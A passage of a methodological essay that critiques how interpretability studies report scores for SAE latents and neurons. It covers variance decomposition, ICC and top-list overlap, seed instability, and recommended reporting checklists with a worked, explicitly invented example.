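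For Pythia-160M's simulation scores, the three terms in the variance formula can be roughly estimated from the published figures as 0.009 between latents, 0.057 between draws and 0.064 for the interaction. With one draw of 239 latents, the actual standard error is 0.24. Scoring all 16,384 latents would leave it at 0.24, while five draws would reduce it to 0.11.

These shifts are suspiciously regular. If the program had drawn texts independently for each latent, lucky and unlucky selections would have largely canceled out over 239 latents, and the draw averages would have differed by only a few hundredths. The averages are also strongly correlated between the two models, at 0.995 for simulation and about as high for purity. The models have different latents, so the cause probably lies in the pipeline. One possible cause is a shared random seed, which could make the program pick texts from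 the same places in every latent's ranked list and present them in the same order. If so, using a separate seed for each latent would remove most of the shift, and the shift in other pipelines could be much smaller than 0.24.

The draw experiment also gave unusually low scores. All five draws scored well below 0.705, the average simulation score for the same SAE and corpus in the corpus experiment, where the explainer saw the ten most strongly activating texts.

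The simulation test may be very small. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as a prediction for every token, but the prompt they print calls for one number per text. If the code follows the prompt and uses the same 20 texts as detection, each score is a correlation between 20 pairs of numbers. For a true correlation of 0.2, the typical error is about 0.21, not far below the 0.25 that the interaction variance implies.

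Latent 2208 in Pythia-160M is the most striking example in the study. Its five explanations were nearly identical, all about algebraic equations or mathematical expressions, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Subtracting the average of each draw narrows the range from 0.91 to 0.55:

| Draw | Score of latent 2208 | Average over all latents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.045 |
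| 1 | 0.729 | 0.273 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.522 | −0.024 |
| 3 | −0.008 | 0.081 | −0.089 |
| 4 | −0.177 | −0.124 | −0.053 |

Latent 2208 scored within 0.09 of the average in four of the five draws, and only its score in draw 1 stands out. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test texts, not the explanations, caused the instability. That seems right, but much of the instability affected the other latents too.

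### Do the rankings change as well?

Van der Ben and colleagues use the ICC(1,1) for draws, which treats a shift shared by all units as unreliability. Suppose three latents score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in one draw and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the next. Their ranking and the gaps between them are the same in both draws, but the ICC(1,1) is 0.6. A version of the ICC that first subtracts each draw's average would be 1. The ICC(2,1), which they use for the other rows, also treats shared shifts as unreliability.

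Large shared shifts can push the ICC(1,1) below zero even if the rankings agree somewhat, so the negative ICCs for simulation don't show that rankings are, as van der Ben and colleagues put it, "less consistent than chance". With the shifts removed, the variance estimates give an ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B. Both are still very low, so the order of the latents changes a great deal from draw to draw.

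The lists of top latents confirm this, since a shift that moves all scores equally can't change a ranking. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best latents under each pair of conditions with the Jaccard index, the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Dividing by the value expected from random lists gives the lift:

$$
J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad
\text{lift}=\frac{J}{k/(2N-k)}
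$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two lists, *k* is their length and *N* is the number of latents. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would. For simulation, the lift between draws was 0.8 on Pythia-160M and 1.0 on Apertus-8B. Two random lists of ten from 239 latents would share 0.4 latents on average, so the two top tens usually shared none.

Paraphrasing had far less effect. On Pythia-160M, the lists shared seven of ten latents for simulation (a lift of 28) and nine for detection (a lift of 43). When the explainer changed, they shared four for simulation but only one for detection, even though detection had an ICC of 0.75.

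Detection averages were almost constant across draws, but the lift was only 2.1 on Pythia-160M and 1.0 on Apertus-8B. The lift was probably low because detection scores from 20 texts come in steps of 0.05, so many latents tie for a place in the top ten. A detection average from this pipeline can therefore be reliable even when its list of best latents is close to random.

### Pipeline choices against SAE types

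The main conclusion of van der Ben and colleagues is that pipeline choices together cause more variance than the type of SAE. They support it with a variance decomposition, shown here in percent, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
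| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE type | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

It's hard to know what these percentages mean. Van der Ben and colleagues describe them as shares of the total variance, and their formula for the total includes differences between latents. But the five rows add up to about 100%, which would leave no variance for those differences. Their model also has no interaction term to account for noise in single scores. Some figures in their text don't match the table either. Draws account for 59% of the simulation variance on Pythia-160M in the text but 50% in the table, and the maximum for SAE type is 11% in the text but 15% in the table.

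The table's percentages can't describe shifts in average scores. On Pythia-160M, the variance of the average simulation score is 16 times as large between draws as between corpora, but the table lists shares of 50% for draws and 38% for corpora. These shares probably include noise in individual latents' scores, which largely cancels out in an average.

Someone who compares the average scores of two SAEs needs to know how much each choice moves the average. The standard deviations between the published averages for Pythia-160M give a rough answer:

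| What changed | Number of versions | Simulation | Detection | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 5 | 0.239 | 0.007 | 0.127 |
| Corpus | 4 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Explainer | 2 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Wording | 4 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| SAE type | 3 | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

SAE type changes the average simulation score more than any pipeline choice except the draw. The SAEs necessarily have different latents, but chance in which latents were selected explains only about 0.02 of the 0.077 difference. The claim that pipeline choices affect averages far more than SAE type does therefore relies heavily on the draw experiment, whose shifts may come from a quirk in the code.

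Van der Ben and colleagues also compare SAE types by Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation across latents. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference was −0.44, between the simulation scores of Matryoshka and standard SAEs. They class this as a small to medium effect. But the difference is about five times its standard error, so it is small only compared with the variation between individual latents. The same two SAE types had a *d* of 0.01 for fuzzing and −0.10 for purity.

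They describe all the effects on Apertus-8B as small, but the difference in detection scores seems larger than that. BatchTopK averaged 0.700 and Matryoshka 0.619, with standard deviations of 0.152 and 0.055. Assuming equal sample sizes, *d* is about 0.7, which is between their thresholds for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). On simulation, Matryoshka scored 0.17 higher than BatchTopK.

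It would be rash to credit these gaps to the SAE type. The Apertus SAEs also differed in size and training length, with 140,000 training steps for BatchTopK and 300,000 for Matryoshka. And BatchTopK's own average depended on the experiment. With the Pile as the corpus and Gemini Flash as the explainer, the averages on Apertus-8B were:

| Experiment | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.532 ± 0.418 | 0.694 ± 0.146 |
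| Explainer | 0.672 ± 0.225 | 0.617 ± 0.052 |
| Wording, original explanations | 0.492 ± 0.437 | 0.703 ± 0.157 |
| SAE type | 0.508 ± 0.436 | 0.700 ± 0.152 |

Each experiment drew its own random sample of roughly 250 latents. In simulation, this explains differences of about 0.03 but not 0.18. Latents with few activating texts tend to have extreme scores, and the explainer experiment may have contained fewer of them. Two runs with nominally the same settings differ as much as BatchTopK and Matryoshka do. This is better evidence than the variance shares for van der Ben and colleagues' warning that one corpus and one draw can't show which type of SAE is more interpretable.

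They used one scorer and one layer per model, and 100 to 267 latents per condition. Because they didn't test every combination of choices, they call the variance estimates approximate. They don't claim that pipeline choices would matter more than SAE type with other scorers, layers or SAEs, or that the scores measure interpretability. They also note that small effect sizes don't prove that the SAE types are equally interpretable.

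### Many units from one model are not many models

Psychologists ran into the problem of shared shifts long before interpretability researchers did. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. Fifty people each read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the experimenter tests whether their average reading times for the two differ. If the list happens to contain familiar nouns and rare verbs, nearly everyone will read the nouns faster, and the result will be highly significant. Testing 500 people would make it even more significant, though another list of words might show no difference.

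The psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. The experimenter treats the words as fixed, as though they were the only words of interest, but then draws a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. To support that conclusion, the experimenter must treat the words as a random sample, just like the participants.

Psychologists who follow Clark's advice compute one test statistic, *F*₁, from the variation between people and another, *F*₂, from the variation between words. They then combine them:

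$$
\frac{1}{\min F'}=\frac{1}{F_1}+\frac{1}{F_2}
$$

Each *F* is roughly the squared effect divided by an error variance, so the combined test divides the squared effect by the sum of the two error variances. Schuurman (2011) discusses an experiment in which an effect was significant by *F*₁ and nearly significant by *F*₂, but had a *p*-value of 0.195 in the combined test. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that using *F*₁ or *F*₂ alone can produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also found that the combined test is too cautious when words vary little.

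Raaijmakers (1999) writes in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique had a profound effect on how psychologists analyze such experiments. But according to Schuurman's summary of the debate, *F*₁ is enough, without the combined test, if the experimenter carefully matches the words in the two conditions or rotates them so that each word appears in both. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they test two explanation methods on the same neurons and images.

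In an interpretability study, neurons correspond to the people and the trained network corresponds to the word list. Scoring all 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 layer is like testing 2,048 people on one list. It can give a very precise average for that layer, but a claim about ResNet-50s in general, or about convolutional networks, requires testing several trained networks. Rotation can't help here because each neuron belongs to only one network.

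The formula for sampling neurons from several layers also applies to several trained models if models take the place of layers. Suppose the average score of one type of SAE has a standard deviation of 0.02 between training runs, and the scores of individual latents within a run have a standard deviation of 0.25. If researchers train one SAE of each of two types and score 5,000 latents in each, the standard error of the gap between the types is 0.029. If they train five of each type and score 1,000 latents in each, the standard error falls to 0.014 with the same total number of scores.

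### What happens when researchers retrain an SAE

Retraining can change an SAE's latents substantially. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if two measures matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on each. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with a different seed, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

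Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. Their looser rule counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a latent with a similar output direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the second group to about 8%. The SAE type also mattered. In a standard SAE with similar sparsity, 81% of latents reappeared nearly always and only 0.3% almost never, although this SAE reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

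Both studies found that recurring latents have higher detection scores on average. Many latents that don't recur still have good explanations. One latent, which Paulo and Belrose describe as responding to definite articles and other words common in legal language, scored 0.91 but had no close counterpart in the second SAE. A latent's high score therefore doesn't show that another training run would find it.

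The average score may change little between seeds even if many of the latents differ, just as two random samples of neurons can have similar averages without sharing any neurons. If every run produces about the same mixture of recurring and one-off latents, the averages should be similar. Paulo and Belrose give a combined average of 0.72 for two seeds, and Gerasimov and colleagues compare recurring latents with one-off latents, not seeds with one another, so the 0.02 in the example above is a guess. Researchers could measure the real value by scoring a few hundred latents from each of several seeds with the same pipeline.

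These experiments retrained only the SAE, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary if the language model were retrained too. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the language model with an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting latents recurred between seeds, but the SAEs could still reach high detection scores. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the latents reflect something the model has learned.

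Researchers face the same problems when they study circuits, which are small parts of a network that are each supposed to account for one behavior, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They usually find a circuit by estimating how much each connection affects the output, averaging over many inputs and keeping the most important connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested this procedure on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B by resampling the input data 100 times, rephrasing prompts and changing the method's settings. The effect of a single connection varied widely from input to input, and nearly every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. Averaging over more inputs should make each connection's estimate more precise, but it can't remove differences that come from the settings.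 The selection step can also magnify small differences, because a slight change in the estimate for a connection near the cut-off can add it to the circuit or remove it.

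## What to report beside an average score

Readers can allow for unscored units, noisy scores and changes in the average from one sample of neurons to another only if a paper reports enough detail to reveal them. An entry such as "0.62 ± 0.25, 50 neurons" is not enough, and some papers leave the ± undefined.

### Standard deviation, standard error or interval?

For the 50 scores behind that entry, the standard deviation is 0.25, the standard error is 0.035 and the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 0.07. Researchers use ± for any of the three, and there are good reasons for each choice.

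The standard deviation describes how much scores vary between units, so it suits readers who will rely on single explanations. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* suggests it for clinical work because a clinician cares about one patient at a time. If a paper also gives the number of units, readers can calculate the standard error.

The standard error measures the uncertainty in the average. Miller recommends printing it in parentheses under each average, next to the number of questions. This takes little space, and readers can combine the standard errors from two papers to judge the difference between their averages. But the confidence level of the range one standard error on either side of the average depends on the sample size. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, it is 68% in large samples and only 58% with three observations.

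A 95% confidence interval means the same thing at any sample size, as Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007) point out in *Error bars in experimental biology*. It can also extend further on one side of the average than on the other, which helps when the average is close to 1. However, it doesn't show the spread between units, which readers can work out only if they know the sample size and the type of interval.

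Now suppose a paper reports 0.62 ± 0.05 for 50 neurons without a label. The 0.05 could be any of the three:

| Meaning of the 0.05 | Standard deviation across neurons | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Standard error | 0.35 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 0.18 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

Nearly every explanation in a sample may be mediocre, or some may be excellent and others useless. In the second case, the average could still be barely above chance.

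Readers can sometimes work out what an unlabelled ± value means, as they can with LINE's. A value of ± 0.25 must be a standard deviation, because 50 scores between 0 and 1 can't produce such a large standard error or confidence-interval half-width. Chen gives the average gap between the scorers Jev and GPT-4 on 400 neurons as 0.0373 ± 0.0061, also unlabelled. If 0.0061 were the standard deviation of the differences, Jev would have beaten GPT-4 on almost every neuron, but it did so on only 256. A standard error fits much better. It implies a standard deviation of 0.122, and if the differences followed a bell curve, Jev would then beat GPT-4 on about 62% of neurons, close to the actual 64%.

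Few readers work out what an unlabeled error bar shows. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students noticed that a graph didn't say what type of error bar it used. The same paper cites earlier evidence that published researchers confuse standard errors with confidence intervals.

The first rule of Cumming and colleagues is therefore to state what the error bars show. Many journals had tightened their guidelines on this by 2012 (Vaux, Fidler and Cumming, *Replicates and repeats*). Machine learning followed later. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) quotes the 2024 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, which asks authors to say whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error and which sources of variation it covers. But the 2026 instructions still let authors answer "No"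 on the checklist and leave error bars out if they justify it, for example because error bars would take too much computation (NeurIPS, 2026). That may be a good reason when error bars require retraining a model several times, but researchers can calculate the standard error across 50 neurons from the 50 scores they already have.

Cumming and colleagues warn against counting repeated measurements of one specimen as independent observations. If researchers score 50 neurons in five draws, they have 250 scores but only 50 neurons. Treating the scores as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25, gives a standard error of 0.25/√250, or 0.016. With the variances assumed earlier for neurons and draws, the standard error is about 0.030, even before adding any shift shared by all neurons.

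The simplest solution is to drop the ± and write "average 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.69), standard deviation across neurons 0.25, 50 neurons".

### The Stability Check

The Stability Check, one of two tools van der Ben and colleagues propose for studies of SAE latents, tests whether latents get similar scores when one part of the pipeline changes. Researchers run the evaluation several times, changing only the part they choose to test, and calculate two numbers. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the lift, which compares the overlap between lists of top latents with the overlap expected by chance, should be at least 2. If either falls short, van der Ben and colleagues advise against using the score for comparisons between papers, or at least urge caution. They recommend varying the draw by default because it is the easiest part to repeat and often the least stable. Passing is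 a minimum requirement and doesn't show that the score measures interpretability.

Their experiments also rule out an easier check, comparing the wording of explanations from different runs, because the explanations stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

The ICC threshold is demanding, since none of the four scores in their study reaches it across draws on either model.

With 250 latents and lists of ten, sharing a single latent gives a lift of 2.6, which is enough to pass the lift threshold. Two random lists share at least one latent about 34% of the time, so a study with only two draws could easily pass by luck. With 50 latents, the same threshold requires four shared latents out of ten. Researchers should therefore report the number of shared latents as well as the lift.

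The check also doesn't directly test the average. Detection fails the check across draws, although its averages barely changed. A paper that makes claims only about averages should report the average in each draw, which requires no extra runs.

### The Minimum Reporting Checklist

The second tool is a list of five fields to fill in. The last column gives an error that each field can expose.

| Field | What van der Ben and colleagues ask for | Error it can expose |
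|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text | The text contains few examples of what some latents respond to |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them | The explainer saw only the strongest activations |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation | One lucky or unlucky draw shifted every score |
| Explainer | Model name and version | A better explainer makes an SAE look better |
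| Stability | ICC, top-list lift or both | Scores of single latents change when researchers repeat the test |

The list is short enough that researchers might use it, and each field records something van der Ben and colleagues varied in their experiments. They used one scorer throughout, so the list has no field for the scorer, although they acknowledge that it can influence scores. In Chen's results, the same explanations of 400 neurons averaged 0.197 when scored by Jev, 0.160 by GPT-4 and 0.125 by an open model with 8 billion parameters. All three results would have identical entries for corpus, sampling and explainer.

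The list also omits how many units the researchers scored, how they selected them and how widely the scores differed. Researchers could fill in all five fields and still report an average over ten hand-picked latents. In their own paper, Van der Ben and colleagues do report the number of latents sampled, the activation threshold and the number of latents that remained for each corpus.

### A fuller list

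The following list keeps their five fields, mostly within the third and seventh rows, and adds the missing ones.

| Item | What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Population and selection | Model, layer or SAE, any filter, and the rule for choosing units | An average over easy or frequently active units presented as an average for the whole network |
| Units attempted and scored | Both numbers, with reasons for the difference | Difficult or rare units dropping out |
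| Score and pipeline | Exact score, explainer, scorer, corpus and selection of inputs | Averages on different scales, or a lenient scorer |
| Spread | Standard deviation and a plot or quantiles | A middling average that hides many failures |
| Interval for the average | Both ends, the type of interval, and the number of layers and models | A result that depends on which units happened to be in the sample |
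| Paired differences | Average difference and its interval on shared units | A real gap hidden by overlapping ranges, or a gap due to chance |
| Repeated draws | Average in each draw and one stability measure | A shift shared by all units |
| Baselines | Scores with shuffled explanations and with a rule that ignores them | Test inputs that give away the answer |
| Data | Every unit's explanation and scores | Mistakes that the researchers didn't look for |

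The choice of score matters because some scores measure the quality of explanations poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores, and only five passed both of their sanity checks. They also want researchers to evaluate explanations on inputs the explainer didn't see, since an explanation can fit peculiarities of the examples it was based on.

It's easy to break this rule by accident. Chen found that the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline uses the same random seed to select the explainer's examples and the test examples. On the 50 latents Chen processed, 10 of the 50 test examples per latent had already appeared in the explainer's prompt. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their test texts as held out, but they also write that the explainer saw the ten most strongly activating texts and that detection used the top ten as positive examples, so readers can't tell whether these were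 the same texts.

Listing the settings may not be enough either. EleutherAI's pipeline has an option named as if it centers each snippet on the strongest activation, but Chen found that turning it on does the opposite, so a paper could report the option accurately and still mislead readers. Printing two or three complete test items in an appendix would reveal such problems.

An interval should be reported with the number of layers or models the units came from, because units from the same layer may have similar scores. Miller likewise recommends reporting the number of groups for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when accounting for the groups.

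For paired comparisons, Miller suggests a table with the difference, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Printing the difference also helps readers spot errors. One of Miller's invented examples compares 83.6% with 87.7% but gives the difference as −3.1 points instead of −4.1. A later table has 86.7% in place of 87.7%, which matches the printed difference.

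A separate error bar for each method can't replace an error bar for the difference between each pair of methods. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that one error bar per model generally can't work for every comparison on a leaderboard. For example, four methods form six pairs, and four error bars usually can't reproduce six different errors.

Chen proposes reporting each score next to the best result from a set of baseline rules that don't use the explanation, which researchers choose before seeing the results. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats all of these baselines and falls to their level or below when the explanations are shuffled. This standard is sensible, but it depends on which rules the researchers think of.

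Publishing each unit's score helps with everything else on the list, because anyone can then calculate a median, a paired interval or the share of neurons above a threshold. For two methods and 50 neurons, the file has 100 rows. Chen could test rules on Neuronpedia's data only because the site had stored the scorers' answer to every test item. When Chen recalculated the scores from these answers, the published score was different in 112 of 1,001 runs. Chen had to rebuild the marks because the site hadn't stored them.

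### The entry "0.62 ± 0.25" written out in full

A paper that followed the list could report the entry as follows. All the numbers in the paragraph and the table are invented, and 0.62, 0.25 and 50 come from the original entry.

> The results describe the 2,048 neurons in one late layer of one image classifier, from which a random number generator selected 54. Method A produced no description for four neurons, even on a second attempt, so the comparison covers the 50 that both methods described. The score is CoSy's AUC, with 50 generated images per description and 1,000 control photographs, none of which the methods saw beforehand. Method A averages 0.62 (95% *t* interval 0.55 to 0.69) and method B averages 0.56 (0.49 to 0.63). A scores 0.06 higher than B on average (paired 95% interval 0.015 to 0.105, correlation 0.8). If the four missing neurons scored anywhere between 0 and 1, A's average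 over all 54 would be between 0.57 and 0.65. The data file contains every description and score.

| Invented results, 50 neurons | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 95% interval | 0.55 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.63 | 0.015 to 0.105 |
| Standard deviation across neurons | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 10th percentile, median, 90th percentile | 0.27, 0.66, 0.93 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.90 | −0.14, 0.06, 0.26 |
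| Range of averages in five draws | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Average with shuffled descriptions | 0.49 | 0.50 | |
| Gain over shuffled descriptions, 95% interval | 0.04 to 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.15 | |

The full version supports the claim that A beats B in this layer, although the intervals for their averages overlap. It also shows that method B's descriptions don't clearly score higher than descriptions of other neurons, so beating B may not be much of an achievement. The original format would have hidden this weakness.

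A's advantage over B is fairly stable across the five draws, but all five used the same image generator, so they provide no evidence about how the two methods would compare if the images came from a different generator.

### If you can afford only 20 to 50 units

A small study can still cover most of the list. With 30 neurons and two methods, it could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a narrow population, such as one layer, and select the neurons at random.
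2. Explain all 30 with both methods and score them on the same inputs.
3. Swap the explanations between neurons and score them again. This requires no new explanations.
4. Repeat the explanation and scoring for ten of the neurons with new inputs and a new random seed.
5. Publish all the scores, preferably as a plot with one dot per neuron and a line joining each neuron's two scores.

*Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* strongly recommends dot plots for small samples because bar charts hide the distribution. A *t* interval is adequate for the average and the paired difference unless the scores cluster near 0 or 1.

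This plan requires 80 explanations and 140 scorings. At the prices assumed earlier for automated detection, the total is about $2.40, so there is little reason to stop at 30 neurons. With crowd workers, the scoring alone costs about $300, based on the $2.16 per explanation implied by the final version of the study of vision neurons. Small samples make most sense when people do the scoring or the explainer is slow.

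The repeat on ten neurons is a rough check. If the noise in single scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, the repeat can detect only a shift of about 0.15 or more shared across one method's scores. It would detect shifts like those van der Ben and colleagues found in simulation scores, but not a shift of 0.05.

The next table shows what a reader can conclude from samples of this size. It assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 for each method and a correlation of 0.8 between methods.

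| Units | Half-width of the interval for an average | Paired gap detectable with 80% power | Highest plausible share of a kind of unit that never appears in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 7% |

A small sample can show that one method beats another by a wide margin in a particular layer, or that explanations there are mostly poor. It can also show that a well-explained neuron exists, if its explanation scores highly again on new inputs. For an average difference of 0.12 across 30 neurons, for example, researchers could write: "Method A scored 0.12 higher than method B on 30 randomly selected neurons of this layer (paired 95% interval 0.06 to 0.18), with one scorer and one image generator."
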